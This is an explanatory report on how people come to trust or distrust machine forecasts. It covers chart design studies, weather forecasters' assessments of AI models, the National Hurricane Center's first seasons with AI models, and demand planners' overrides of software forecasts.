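People trusted a chart more if they thought it included all the important elements of the data, liked it, and found it easy to understand. When their other ratings were the same, each extra point on these ratings went with 0.24, 0.23 and 0.14 points more trust, respectively. Trust in the data was most strongly linked to perceived accuracy, with each extra point going with 0.56 points more trust. Someone who trusts a chart for any reason will probably also call its data accurate, so these figures don't show that people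 recognised accurate data.

The evidence on complexity is stronger because the researchers assigned chart complexity at random. People trusted the data less when the chart was more complex. They also trusted complex line charts less than simple ones, but complexity made no such difference for bar charts. People who saw complex charts even rated the data source as less clearly displayed, although every chart displayed it the same way. People also trusted the data more when it was labeled as COVID-19 data than when it was labeled as crop disease data, and data quality can't explain this difference because the numbers were identical.

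*Trustworthy by Design* (McKinley, Pandey and Ottley, 2025) reports how people explained their trust in charts in their own words. Forty people ranked charts from news outlets, scientists, governments and infographics. Clarity was by far the most common reason, mentioned by 31 of the 37 people whose answers were analysed, followed by chart type and source. Each person tended to give similar reasons every time, but people disagreed with one another. One participant found an illustrated guide to a basketball dispute "fun to look at and easy to follow", while another found it "meandering and cluttered". Someone else suspected that infographics in general were designed to hide the data.

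McKinley and colleagues advise designers to keep charts clear, cite credible sources and make the charts look good. The first two suggestions can help readers judge a forecast, because a clear chart is easier to check and readers can look up a cited source. Polish might show that someone took care, but a developer can also polish a chart of a bad forecast. Neither study tested whether the charts people trusted most led them to better conclusions.

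### Material that only reassures

In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues define "trust junk" as visual material that raises trust but has no meaningful link to the model or its data. They examined 65 papers and drew nine common claims from 40 of them, including claims that showing uncertainty, offering more views of the data and adding interactive controls each increase trust. For each claim, they describe how the same design choice could inform, confuse or mislead readers.

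Their examples include the logos of respected organisations and buttons that do nothing, like those at some pedestrian crossings. They also cite research in which explanations that added no information raised trust as much as real ones. Fake buttons are a particular worry for forecasts, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that people prefer models they can adjust, even slightly, and a fake control might exploit that preference.

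The review lists risks, so it can't show how common trust junk is or how much harm it does. The line between trust junk and useful information is also unclear. A national weather service's logo is useful if it truthfully identifies who made the forecast, because people can look up the service's record. But the logo, like a general description of the training data, can't help the operator decide whether to doubt tonight's forecast.

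### One forecast in two charts

Suppose the eight models forecast inflows of 118, 127, 133, 138, 141, 146, 154 and 163 million litres, which average 140 million. Everything on both hypothetical charts is true.

| Part of the display | Informative chart | Reassuring chart |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Eight grey lines and a darker line for their average | One smooth blue line ending at 140 million litres |
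| Limit | A line at 150 million litres, which two models exceed | None |
| Models | "Five of the eight models use the same radar" | "Powered by eight leading AI models" |
| Record | "In past storms, the average was typically off by 18 million litres" | "Trained on ten years of data" |
| Control | A switch that hides the models that need the silent gauge | A slider that changes the colours |

The reassuring chart shows the operator that the forecast is below the limit, so she may send the extra crew home. The informative chart shows her the limit and the typical error, so she can work out, as in the earlier example, that the chance of exceeding 150 million is about 29%, high enough to justify calling the crew.

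The informative chart also shows that the models' agreement is misleading. The eight forecasts have a standard deviation of about 14.5 million litres. If their errors were independent, their average would typically be off by only about 5 million litres, not 18 million, so the models must share much of their error, perhaps because of the radar.

Judging by the experiments above, many people would probably rate the reassuring chart as more trustworthy because it has a single line and is easy to read. A company that chose between charts by asking users which they trusted more could easily choose the worse one.

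### Whether a chart should make readers pause

The informative chart can also be attractive and easy to read. Grey lines, direct labels and a visible limit make the disagreement easier to see, which helps an operator on a night shift who has little time to decode a complicated chart. Hu, Endert and Xiong note in *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* that some studies find more trust in simple displays, while others find that showing uncertainty produces better-calibrated trust and better decisions. Both findings can be true, since a display can raise trust without making it more accurate.

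In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, a research agenda from October 2026, Marai, Baaden and colleagues argue that designers have focused too much on raising trust. They say earlier work often assumed people would be reluctant to use AI, whereas many now rely on it too much. In their own experience, clinicians unconditionally trusted a system's predictions about patients, including some that the developers knew were wrong. The system had a gallery of similar patients that could have helped people understand its predictions. The people who helped build the system liked the gallery, but wider audiences neither used it nor saw its value.

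This suggests that explanations people have to explore will mostly reach those who are already curious. Marai and colleagues compare the rest to users of spam filters, who don't care how the filter works even when it fails. Marai and colleagues also see value in slow, deliberate thinking, particularly when the stakes are high, and want displays that reduce over-reliance on AI without making people reject it altogether.

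The problem they describe is plausible, but their evidence comes largely from their own projects, and they don't report an experiment in which a display made people more sceptical. Prompting doubt also had drawbacks in earlier experiments. Data-quality tags slowed people down while most of them still used the doubtful data, and a "low confidence" label moved some people away from the decision that paid best.

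A pause is most useful when it could change the decision. If all eight models forecast less than 120 million litres, it hardly matters which is best, and the operator would soon start dismissing a warning that appeared every night. If some forecasts are above 150 million litres and others are below, the software could prompt her to check the radar or the gauge before she decides. It should also prompt her when an important input is missing or the weather is unlike anything in the training data, because the models could then produce similar forecasts that are all wrong.

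A fair test of such a prompt would need both good and bad forecasts, as would a test of data-quality flags. The prompt would improve calibration only if it made people check bad forecasts more often than good ones, or if checking helped them tell the two apart.

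## How forecasters and operators decide whether to trust a new system

Most of the experiments described so far gave people an hour or less with a system they would never use again, but professionals can spend months evaluating a new one. They can ask who built it, test it on storms they remember, and compare it with their existing tools before relying on it. Weather forecasters are a good group to study because they have worked with computer models for decades and soon learn whether a forecast was right.

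### A first look at a new storm model

Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters from the US National Weather Service (NWS) between October 2021 and May 2022 for *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*. Nine forecasters assessed a neural network that estimated whether a storm would be a supercell (a rotating storm), part of a line of storms, or disorganised. The other seven assessed a model that estimated the chance of hail at least 2.5 centimetres across. Both models were new to the forecasters and made predictions up to 36 hours ahead.

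Before the interview, the forecasters rated 20 kinds of information about a new model as essential, useful or unnecessary. At least half called it essential to know how accurate the model had been, when it tended to fail, how it compared with other models and with observations, and which inputs it used. They also wanted to explore its output and see the inputs behind it. Fewer than half called it essential to know the name of the developer or the AI technique, or to see rankings or heatmaps of the most important inputs, which developers who work on explaining AI put a lot of effort into.

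In the interview, each forecaster read a short introduction and was asked to rate the model's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. Three declined because they didn't know enough, and the others gave ratings from 2 to 8. The forecasters then read descriptions of six aspects of the model and sorted them by their effect on its trustworthiness.

| Information | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
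| Past accuracy | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| AI technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training (counts published for 14 people) | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input data (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Use with a second weather model (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Comparison with the official hail outlook (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

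Some forecasters trusted the model more after reading about its developers, either because they recognised the institutions or because they liked that the team included working forecasters. Five others were unmoved, and said that it didn't matter or took it for granted that the developers were experts. Knowing that people had labelled the storm images used to train the storm-type model reassured some forecasters, but others pointed out that experts often disagree about a storm's type.

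The developers had trained the network on output from one weather model and then applied it to output from another, which drew the most critical reactions. Two forecasters trusted the network less for this reason. Their concern was reasonable, because a model that did well in training can forecast poorly when its inputs change.

Almost everything else raised trust, but this doesn't show that the forecasters could tell a good model from a bad one, because Cains and colleagues did not include a version with poor accuracy or unsuitable training data. As with the loan models that Drozdal and colleagues showed to students, some of the increase may have come simply from seeing more information.

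### Forecasts that look right

Many forecasters judged the new model by whether its storms developed as they would expect. This is a good way to catch absurd output and takes only a few seconds. Its drawback is that output will also look odd when the model is right and the forecaster is wrong, which is when a model is most useful.

Suppose a forecaster gets 80% of storms right, a model gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. They disagree when only the model is right (0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of storms) or only the forecaster is right (0.8 × 0.1 = 8%). The model is right in 18/26, or 69%, of these disagreements, so a forecaster who treated every one as the model's mistake would usually be wrong.

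One forecaster had a better response when the storm-type model showed a likely supercell in an unexpected place, behind the main line of storms. The forecaster wanted to look up the inputs, such as the measure of rotation, to see what had caused the prediction. Such a check can reveal a fault in the data or something the forecaster has missed.

### Trying it on remembered storms

Even forecasters who gave high final ratings weren't ready to rely on the models. One raised a rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience before trusting the hail model further. Another said that using a model once or twice wasn't enough, and that "it's got to be multiple cases that I've used myself".

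Cains and colleagues describe trust as developing over time in three phases, which can overlap. Forecasters first learn about the model and check whether it makes sense. Then, outside live work, they study its past accuracy, its failures and its predictions for old cases. Finally, they watch it during real weather and may start to use it.

This process can produce the kind of specific trust that Lee and See recommend. One forecaster described building a mental catalogue of which models do best in which weather. Another had a favourite model and knew its weaknesses well enough to adjust for them.

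Old cases can mislead, though, if forecasters choose them badly. One forecaster said that colleagues sometimes run a new tool after an event to see whether it would have helped. If they do this mainly after their own mistakes, the tool will look better than it is. For example, suppose the tool and the forecasters each misjudge 20% of events, and their errors are independent. On the events that the forecasters got wrong, the tool will be right 80% of the time, although it is no better than they are. They should also test it on cases they got right, including quiet days when it might have raised a false alarm. The developers must not have trained the tool on any of these cases, or its success may only show that it has memorized them.

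Forecasters also have little time for such tests. Several described having more information than they could look at, especially in dangerous weather. They wanted training before the storm season on how a model worked, and something they could read quickly during a storm. They liked the storm-type forecasts because they had nothing similar, whereas the hail forecasts resembled an official product they already used. An accurate model can therefore go unused because it adds nothing forecasters need.

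### What forecasters thought of AI

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, added interviews with 13 more forecasters, who assessed a model for coastal fog. The last interview was in July 2023. The 29 people in this second study include the 16 from the first, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

The interviewers told 17 of the forecasters from the start that the model was AI. With the other 12, they called it "new guidance" and revealed at the end that it was AI. None of the 12 said this made them think less of it, and some became more enthusiastic. One said that "guidance is just that, guidance", and that the label made no difference. These forecasters had just spent an hour or more examining a model, whereas many respondents to the Met Office's public survey had little but the label to judge by.

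The forecasters preferred the term "machine learning", and only one of the 29 preferred "artificial intelligence". Some associated AI with films in which it goes wrong but knew machine learning from conferences and scientific papers.

Some forecasters were hopeful about AI for mistaken reasons. Several thought that AI models continually learn from their errors, but developers usually train a model once and retrain it only occasionally. A forecaster who believes this might dismiss an error too easily, expecting the model to correct itself before the next storm. Another forecaster welcomed AI as free of human bias, but models can learn bias from their data, including from the people who label it.

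Several forecasters doubted, with good reason, that AI could predict extreme events when its training data contained so few. One with a research background in machine learning feared that people would come to trust a tool and then use it in conditions it had not been trained for. Experience with the tool doesn't remove this risk by itself, because most of that experience comes from ordinary days.

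No interviewee opposed the use of AI, but Wirz and colleagues warn that opponents may have declined to take part or not voiced their views. Forecasters in the later interviews had more hands-on experience of AI and attached more conditions to their support. The earlier and later groups also worked on different hazards and in different regions, so experience may not explain the difference.

In these interviews, forecasters gave reasons that a trust rating would not capture, such as an unmet need or a doubt about the training data. The interviews can't show whether the forecasters' judgments were right, because nobody compared their ratings with the models' later accuracy. Nobody observed whether the forecasters used the models, either.

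### Opinions and scores in a testbed

McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* describes a spring 2024 trial that compared opinions with accuracy. Forecasters and researchers at a US government testbed rated seven-day forecasts from three AI models and from the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American physics-based model. They rated GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the most popular AI model, best on four. The two models' average ratings did not differ significantly.

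The participants favoured GFS more often than objective scores did. McGovern suggests they probably preferred its more realistic detail. Detail in a forecast seven days ahead can be misleading. Suppose 10 millimetres of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast of 10 for one town and 0 for the other looks like real weather, but its average squared error is 50, because half the time it is wrong by 10 in both places. A forecast of 5 for each town looks vague and is never exactly right, but its squared error is always 25. Developers often train AI models to minimise this kind of error, which encourages smooth forecasts like the second one.

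Forecasters may still have good reason to prefer detail, because the shape of a weather system can help them judge which hazards to expect. The AI forecasts also changed more from one run to the next, which makes them harder to use. But the trial shows that even people who work with weather models can rate a forecast partly on how realistic it looks. Participants also said knowing the developers mattered least to their trust in AI models, which agrees with the earlier survey of 16 forecasters.

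### The first hurricane season with AI

In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center used the new AI weather models in live forecasting for the first time. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, staff tested the models first, then began using them during the season as they gained experience. One model came from Google DeepMind, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that Google's engineers worked closely with scientists from the center and Colorado State University to develop it.

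*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the models with the center's official forecasts, which human forecasters issue after studying the available models. The table shows the average distance between a storm's predicted and true positions, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
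|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's Atlantic errors were 15–18% smaller than the official ones from 24 to 72 hours ahead, though Cangialosi and colleagues call this advantage slight. Hogsett said that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, which fits the Atlantic record for 2023 to 2025 as a whole but not the 2025 track forecasts.

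Forecasts of storm strength were closer in accuracy. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's and the official forecast's average errors were within 1.5 knots of each other at every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every lead time, by 0.7 to 2.7 knots.

The forecasters' caution was defensible, although with hindsight they could have predicted tracks better by copying DeepMind's forecasts more often. The model had no record from earlier seasons, and it missed the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. The 120-hour comparison in the Atlantic covers only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same storms, so their errors are not independent.

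The center usually handles such uncertainty by blending several good models. Hogsett argues that AI and physics-based models complement each other because they make different kinds of errors. The larger the gap in accuracy between two models, the less correlated their errors must be for a blend to help. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, the European weather centre's ECMWF model had an average error of 102.7 nautical miles, compared with 66.5 for DeepMind's. If we treat these as typical errors in the earlier formula for the best weight, adding the European model helps only if the correlation between the errors is below 66.5/102.7, or about 0.65. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight on DeepMind is about 0.88, and equal weights would produce a typical error of about 74 nautical miles, worse than using DeepMind alone. A blend is therefore safest when nobody knows which model is best, but forecasters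 should adjust the weights as evidence accumulates.

### What changed in 2026

By early 2026, Hogsett described 2024 and 2025 as years of learning and building trust, and said the center was ready to add the AI models to its standard tools. The center also planned a preseason review of which models to include in its blends. The cone it draws around a storm's predicted track became up to 8% narrower at most ranges. The center sets the cone's width so that two-thirds of its official errors over the previous five years would fall inside it, so this change didn't depend on anyone's trust in AI.

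*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that DeepMind's model had predicted tracks better than the official forecasts so far that season in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, not from the center's own verification, which it publishes after the season.

Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida Panhandle in October. Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models had at first pointed towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model had pointed to the Panhandle from the start. DeepMind's model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the center's blended forecast. One striking success is weak evidence about a model, and Hogsett warned against judging models by single storms even while praising the AI forecasts of Hurricane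 Melissa in 2025.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims that its forecasts can give an extra day of warning. The 2025 Atlantic figures support this if DeepMind's model is compared with the European model, since its error 72 hours ahead was about the same as the European model's 48 hours ahead (65.2 nautical miles). But the official forecast was about that accurate 63 hours ahead, so the gain over what the public already received was closer to nine hours. Forecasters therefore need to know which forecast a developer is using for comparison before they can judge such a claim.

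One AI model's success is also weak evidence of how well others will perform. Lowry (2026) makes this point about hurricane models in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. A forecaster who trusted or distrusted all these models equally would ignore large differences in quality.

### What human forecasters still add

Michael Brennan, the center's director, told Meszaros that human forecasters provide continuity. A model's predicted track can jump from one six-hour update to the next, and people planning an evacuation can't reverse their plans each time. From 2023 to 2025, the official track forecasts changed less between updates than those from the main physics-based models and blends that Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with.

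Forecasters who change the official track gradually fall behind when a sudden shift in the model is correct. Suppose a forecaster moves the official track halfway towards the latest model at each update. If the model shifts by 100 miles and stays there, the official track is still 50 miles away after the first update and 25 after the second. If the shift was a blip, moving only halfway avoids half the error. The right pace depends on how often that model's sudden shifts turn out to be right, which forecasters can learn only by following it through many storms.

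Forecasters also predict rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues scored these forecasts with the critical success index:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

For storms that intensified rapidly between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models available at the time, which shows that forecasters improved on those models. DeepMind's model became available only partway through 2025, so the three-year figures can't show whether forecasters also outperformed it.

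Finally, forecasters turn a track and a wind speed into warnings about hazards such as flooding. Brennan considers this the part people most need to pay attention to. A better track forecast helps with this work but doesn't replace it.

Forecasters can do all of this without knowing exactly how a model reaches its answer, but many would like to know. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, told Meszaros that the AI models make him and his colleagues uncomfortable because "we like to know *why* you're getting the right answer". An explanation could help them predict when a model will fail. Without one, they have to rely on the model's record, which becomes less informative whenever the developer changes the model. Michael Lowry said that developers update AI models within months or even weeks, but update traditional models once a year at most. One remedy is to run each new version on past storms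 it was not trained on, which gives forecasters an initial record to judge it by.

### A trial at the sewage works

Hurricane forecasters can compare many models, and the National Hurricane Center publishes how accurate each one was. A sewage operator may have only one forecast and a sales presentation, but she can still check the software's accuracy by running it for a while and comparing its forecasts with what happens before she acts on them.

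Each evening, she would write down her own estimate before seeing the software's, because once she has seen a figure such as 140 million litres, her own is no longer independent. The next morning, she would add the true inflow. About 20 nights could reveal a large difference in accuracy in ordinary weather. Storms are too rare to test this way, so she could ask the developer to run the software on past storms it did not learn from, using only the data available beforehand.

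The trial should measure the inflow as well as whether sewage spilled. If the operator empties the tank because of the forecast and nothing spills, she still can't tell whether the forecast was right. The inflow shows how much water arrived, whether or not she emptied the tank.

She should also note which gauges were working and which software version was running, so she knows which nights the record applies to.

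### Who gets the blame

Even a successful trial may not persuade an operator to follow the software if she will take the blame for its mistakes. Wirz and colleagues point out that only human forecasters have the authority to issue warnings in the National Weather Service. They remain responsible for a warning whichever model they relied on. In the published interviews, forecasters talk about protecting the public and about losing their jobs to AI, but the studies did not measure how fear of blame affected their use of a model. The argument about blame is therefore an inference from forecasters' incentives.

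Suppose the software would lead the operator to the wrong decision on 10% of difficult nights, and her own judgment would do so on 15%. If a spill is equally bad either way, the works should want her to follow the software. But she may also consider how her managers will react. Following the software is better for her only if

0.10 × blame for following it wrongly < 0.15 × blame for her own error

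This holds only if she gets less than 1.5 times as much blame for a mistake made with the software as for one of her own. If managers call her own mistakes bad luck but treat reliance on an unfamiliar program as carelessness, she may get twice the blame. She would then be better off ignoring the software, even though she knows it is more accurate.

Incentives can also cause over-reliance. If managers ask an operator for a written explanation every time she departs from the forecast, but never when she follows it, she may follow it even on nights when a gauge has failed. Her colleagues might conclude that she trusts the software, when she is trying to avoid writing an explanation.

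A better display won't solve either problem. It would help more if managers and operators agreed in advance when to follow the software, and if managers judged each decision by what the operator could have known at the time. A saved copy of the screen would show the forecast, its range and any data warnings the operator saw.

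## What planners' overrides reveal about trust and accuracy

Many retailers and manufacturers use planning software that stores each machine forecast, the planner's change to it (an override) and the sales that followed. Researchers can use these records to check whether planners override forecasts at the right times. A planner who fully trusts the software will still change its forecast if she learns that a big customer has just cancelled an order, so an override is not necessarily a sign of distrust.

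### How a forecast reaches the warehouse

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasting at a large consumer-goods company that supplies one of China's biggest online retailers. The retailer sends the company its demand forecast for the next 13 weeks. The company's software matches the retailer's product codes to its own, estimates how much of the total demand will come from this customer and each region, and produces a forecast for each product. It then weighs the company's forecast against the retailer's, formats the result, and sends it to the people who schedule production and deliveries.

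Planners may override a forecast because they know about a promotion or hear from marketing that a product is moving to a different sales channel. Sometimes they also have to use their own knowledge to make up for company data that are less detailed or less recent than usual. An override can therefore be a response to poor data even when the planner has no complaint about the software.

Planners in different companies override at very different rates. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, which describes four companies, reports that forecasters at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the software's forecasts, while those at a retailer changed about 8%. But the retailer's four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so each of them still changed about 520 a week. Their low rate probably reflects limited time more than trust in the software.

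### Forecast value added

Forecast value added measures how much an override improved the forecast:

forecast value added = |machine forecast − sales| − |released forecast − sales|

Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 cases of lemonade, the planner raises this to 130, and customers buy 120. The error falls from 20 to 10, so the override's value added is 10. Any figure between 100 and 140 would have reduced the error. If customers had bought only 95 cases, the error would have risen from 5 to 35, and the value added would have been −30. Doherty (2024) explains that companies can cut wasted effort by evaluating each point at which people change the forecast.

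An override can reduce a forecast's error by no more than the size of that error, but it can increase the error by much more. Overriding therefore becomes riskier as the software's forecasts improve. If the software is off by only 5 cases, a 30-case override in either direction makes the forecast worse.

The share of overrides that help is hard to interpret without knowing how large the changes were. If the machine's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 20 cases, a planner who tossed a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 30 cases would improve only about 23% of forecasts, but nearly 50% if the changes were tiny. A 50% success rate could therefore be guesswork if the changes are small, but it takes some knowledge if they are large.

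### Cuts help more than increases

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Overrides typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets. Planners who lowered a forecast typically improved it, especially with large cuts. Increases were more likely than cuts to make forecasts worse.

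*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, an earlier study of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, found a similar pattern. Overrides improved average accuracy in three of the companies. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often did damage. This makes sense if planners make large changes when they have important news and small ones when a number just looks wrong to them.

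Optimism is one likely reason increases do worse than cuts. Planners may also have stronger reasons for a cut, such as a cancelled order, than for an increase, such as a hope that a promotion will go well.

Sales records may also make cuts to a forecast look more accurate than they were, because they don't show unmet demand. If a planner cuts a forecast from 100 units to 60 and the shop stocks only 60, the cut will look perfect even if customers wanted 100.

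Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or uninformative cues. In a 2024 talk, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin listed a large error in the previous forecast as one reason planners override the software. Suppose the software forecasts 100 cases and a passing coach party pushes sales to 160. A planner who then raises next week's forecast to 130 is treating a chance event as a lasting change. People who abandon a model after seeing it err make a similar mistake, although this planner may still think the software is good in general.

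Even relevant information can mislead forecasters. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* reports two experiments in which forecasters received a statistical forecast, the average effect of past promotions, and further details about the upcoming promotion. The details distracted them from the average effect, and they misinterpreted the information. If past promotions raised sales by 40% on average, for example, an enthusiastic note from the sales team is seldom a good reason to expect an 80% increase.

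A company can correct some of these errors without persuading planners to change. Fildes and colleagues improved the adjusted forecasts by removing bias. In a simple version, a company might find that when planners add 30 cases, sales usually exceed the machine forecast by only 12. It would then keep 40% of each increase.

### Thirty million grocery forecasts

The largest of these datasets comes from a European grocery retailer that used an AI system. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) analysed 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. According to *Trust the machine!*, a summary by the German university KLU, planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, and half of the changes improved the forecast.

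Price, freshness and discounts were important factors in which products' forecasts planners overrode. Planners made large increases, such as doubling the forecast, more often than large cuts, but the increases were often inaccurate and less accurate than the cuts. Overall, the overrides did not improve accuracy.

Some planners adjusted for weather or a discount that the system had already taken into account. Suppose the system expects to sell 100 cases in a normal week and raises this to 140 for a promotion. A planner sees the promotion in her calendar and adds another 40, making the forecast 180. If customers buy 145, her override increases the error from 5 to 35. She may have added the 40 because she didn't know the forecast already included the promotion, not because she distrusted the software.

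When planners knew something the system didn't, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, their chance of improving the forecast could rise above 70%. But they also overrode many forecasts without such knowledge. They left 95% of forecasts unchanged, but the records can't show how many of those they had looked at, so the low override rate is weak evidence that they trusted the system.

### When people should step in

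Records of overrides cover only the forecasts that planners chose to change, which may have been unusual to begin with. Revilla and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,888 products to three levels of human involvement. The software forecast 873 products alone. For 746, planners could intervene at the two main steps, where they adjusted the customer's share of demand and the balance between the two companies' forecasts. For the other 269, they worked with the software at all six steps. All 15 planners had more than four years' experience and did not know about the experiment's conditions.

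The table shows the estimated average error as a percentage of actual demand. New products had been on sale for less than six months.

| Product and time ahead | Software alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New, 13 weeks | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established, 2 weeks | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established, 13 weeks | 159% | 135% | 78% |

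For new products, full planner involvement more than doubled the forecast error, while limited involvement did not differ significantly from the software alone. For established products, full involvement halved the error 13 weeks ahead, but limited involvement worked best two weeks ahead.

With a new product, both the planner and the software have little sales history to work from, and people easily see patterns in a few noisy weeks. The software could also draw on the retailer's own signals and scheduled promotions. Even so, many managers would probably have expected a planner's judgment to be more valuable for new products, because the software has less data to learn from.

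The description of the 13-week figures is ambiguous. They may be forecast divided by demand, in which case 100% would be a perfect forecast. Even then, full involvement would be best for established products and worst for new ones.

The timing is a bigger limitation. The experiment ran for 50 weeks, but the analysis used only the last one, in April 2020, when China was emerging from its first COVID-19 lockdowns. People may have helped with established products because they knew the sales history had become misleading, an advantage they might not have in a normal year. The worst result also comes from few products, since only about a quarter of the products were new and probably about 70 of those had full human involvement.

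The experiment shows where the software was worth relying on, but it doesn't show where planners trusted it. A planner who went by the results would have left new products mostly to the software and spent the time on long-range forecasts for established products.

### When the new system is called AI

*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at how planners respond to accuracy. It reports two laboratory experiments that varied whether a forecast came from "AI" or a "model" and how well it performed. It also analyses about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system.

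| Question | Laboratory | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Did people change AI forecasts more, apart from any effect of performance? | No significant difference | Yes |
| Did performance affect how much people changed forecasts? | Yes | Yes |
| Did poor performance provoke a stronger response when the forecasts came from AI? | Yes | Yes |

Planners lowered forecasts that ran too high, raised those that ran too low, and made smaller changes as the system improved. This is some of the best evidence from real work that people rely more on forecasts that are more accurate. But the changes shrank partly because there was less to correct, since a forecast that is off by 40 cases needs a bigger correction than one that is off by 10.

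The stronger response to poor AI performance is harder to justify. In the laboratory, participants who saw the same poor performance made larger changes to the forecasts when they were labeled as AI-generated. John Aloysius, one of the researchers, attributes this to higher expectations of AI, which lead to "greater disappointment if the AI performs poorly". Some extra reaction is reasonable, because a planner who expected more can learn more from a failure. But the size of an override should depend on how far off the current forecast seems to be, and disappointment is a poor guide to that.

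The retailer's data can't isolate the label's effect, because the AI system was also newer and worked differently. Planners may have changed its forecasts more because they hadn't yet learned how it behaved. McKinley, Brau and Aloysius found no direct effect of the label in the laboratory, which makes this explanation more plausible. The Met Office's survey showed a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar forecasts.

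### Overrides that raised profit

A field experiment at a car parts chain gives the strongest reason to be cautious about concluding, from the evidence so far, that companies should mostly discourage overrides. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report that letting merchants (the staff who manage the product range) override forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving everything to the software. Merchants changed the forecasts that an algorithm used to decide what to stock, but not the algorithm's final decision.

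The experiment covered 17,476 parts and 24 merchants. According to its web appendix, the highest-earning tenth of parts accounted for about 66% of the total gain in profit, and the top fifth for 97%. In two of the lower-earning tenths, overrides significantly reduced profit. Yet among established parts, merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of the lower-earning half, almost as often as for the higher-earning half (82%).

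Overrides also helped most where the software was weakest. For parts with growing sales, the mean squared error fell from 5.98 to 2.35 on Kesavan and colleagues' scale, while for established parts it hardly changed (2.26 and 2.25). This seems to conflict with the results for new products in China, but a growing product isn't necessarily new. A car-parts merchant may also know things about demand that consumer-goods planners don't, such as which car models are reaching the age when they need repairs.

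The appendix also shows how to tell whether overrides contain real information. Write e for the software's error (forecast minus demand) and d for the merchant's change. The new error is e + d, so

change in mean squared error = average of d² + 2 × average of (e × d)

Any change to the forecast makes the first term positive. The override reduces the error only if the second term is negative enough to outweigh the first, so merchants must usually cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In the experiment, the average of d² was about 2,361 and the average of e × d was about −2,065, so the mean squared error fell by about 1,768.

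These figures can also be used to check whether the merchants' changes were too large. Keeping a fraction k of every change would have altered the mean squared error by 2,361k² − 4,130k, which is lowest at k = 2,065/2,361, or about 0.87. The error would then have fallen by 1,806, only slightly more than it actually did. The merchants' changes were therefore close to the right size on average, although squared errors give most weight to a few very large changes.

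For other planners, the best fraction could be much lower. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, developed a method in which an algorithm learns how to weigh human judgment against a model's predictions. Its forecasts were more accurate than those people adjusted directly. With this method, planners can contribute what they know without judging how much to change the software's forecast.

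### How a less accurate forecast can earn more

In the spare-parts experiment, overrides raised profit more for parts from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but they did not significantly improve accuracy for either group. Overrides can raise profit without improving accuracy because some errors cost more than others.

Forecast errors cost more on some products than on others. Suppose a planner's overrides reduce the error by 10 units on a part that earns £50 a unit, and increase it by 10 units on each of three parts that earn £2 a unit. The average error across the four parts rises by 5 units, but if every unit of error costs a sale, the company gains £500 and loses £60.

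The direction of an error can matter just as much. Imagine that customers are equally likely to want 80, 100 or 120 units of a product. Each unit sold earns £40, each unsold unit costs £10, and the shop orders exactly what the forecast shows.

| | Forecast of 100 | Planner's override to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 13.3 units | 20 units |
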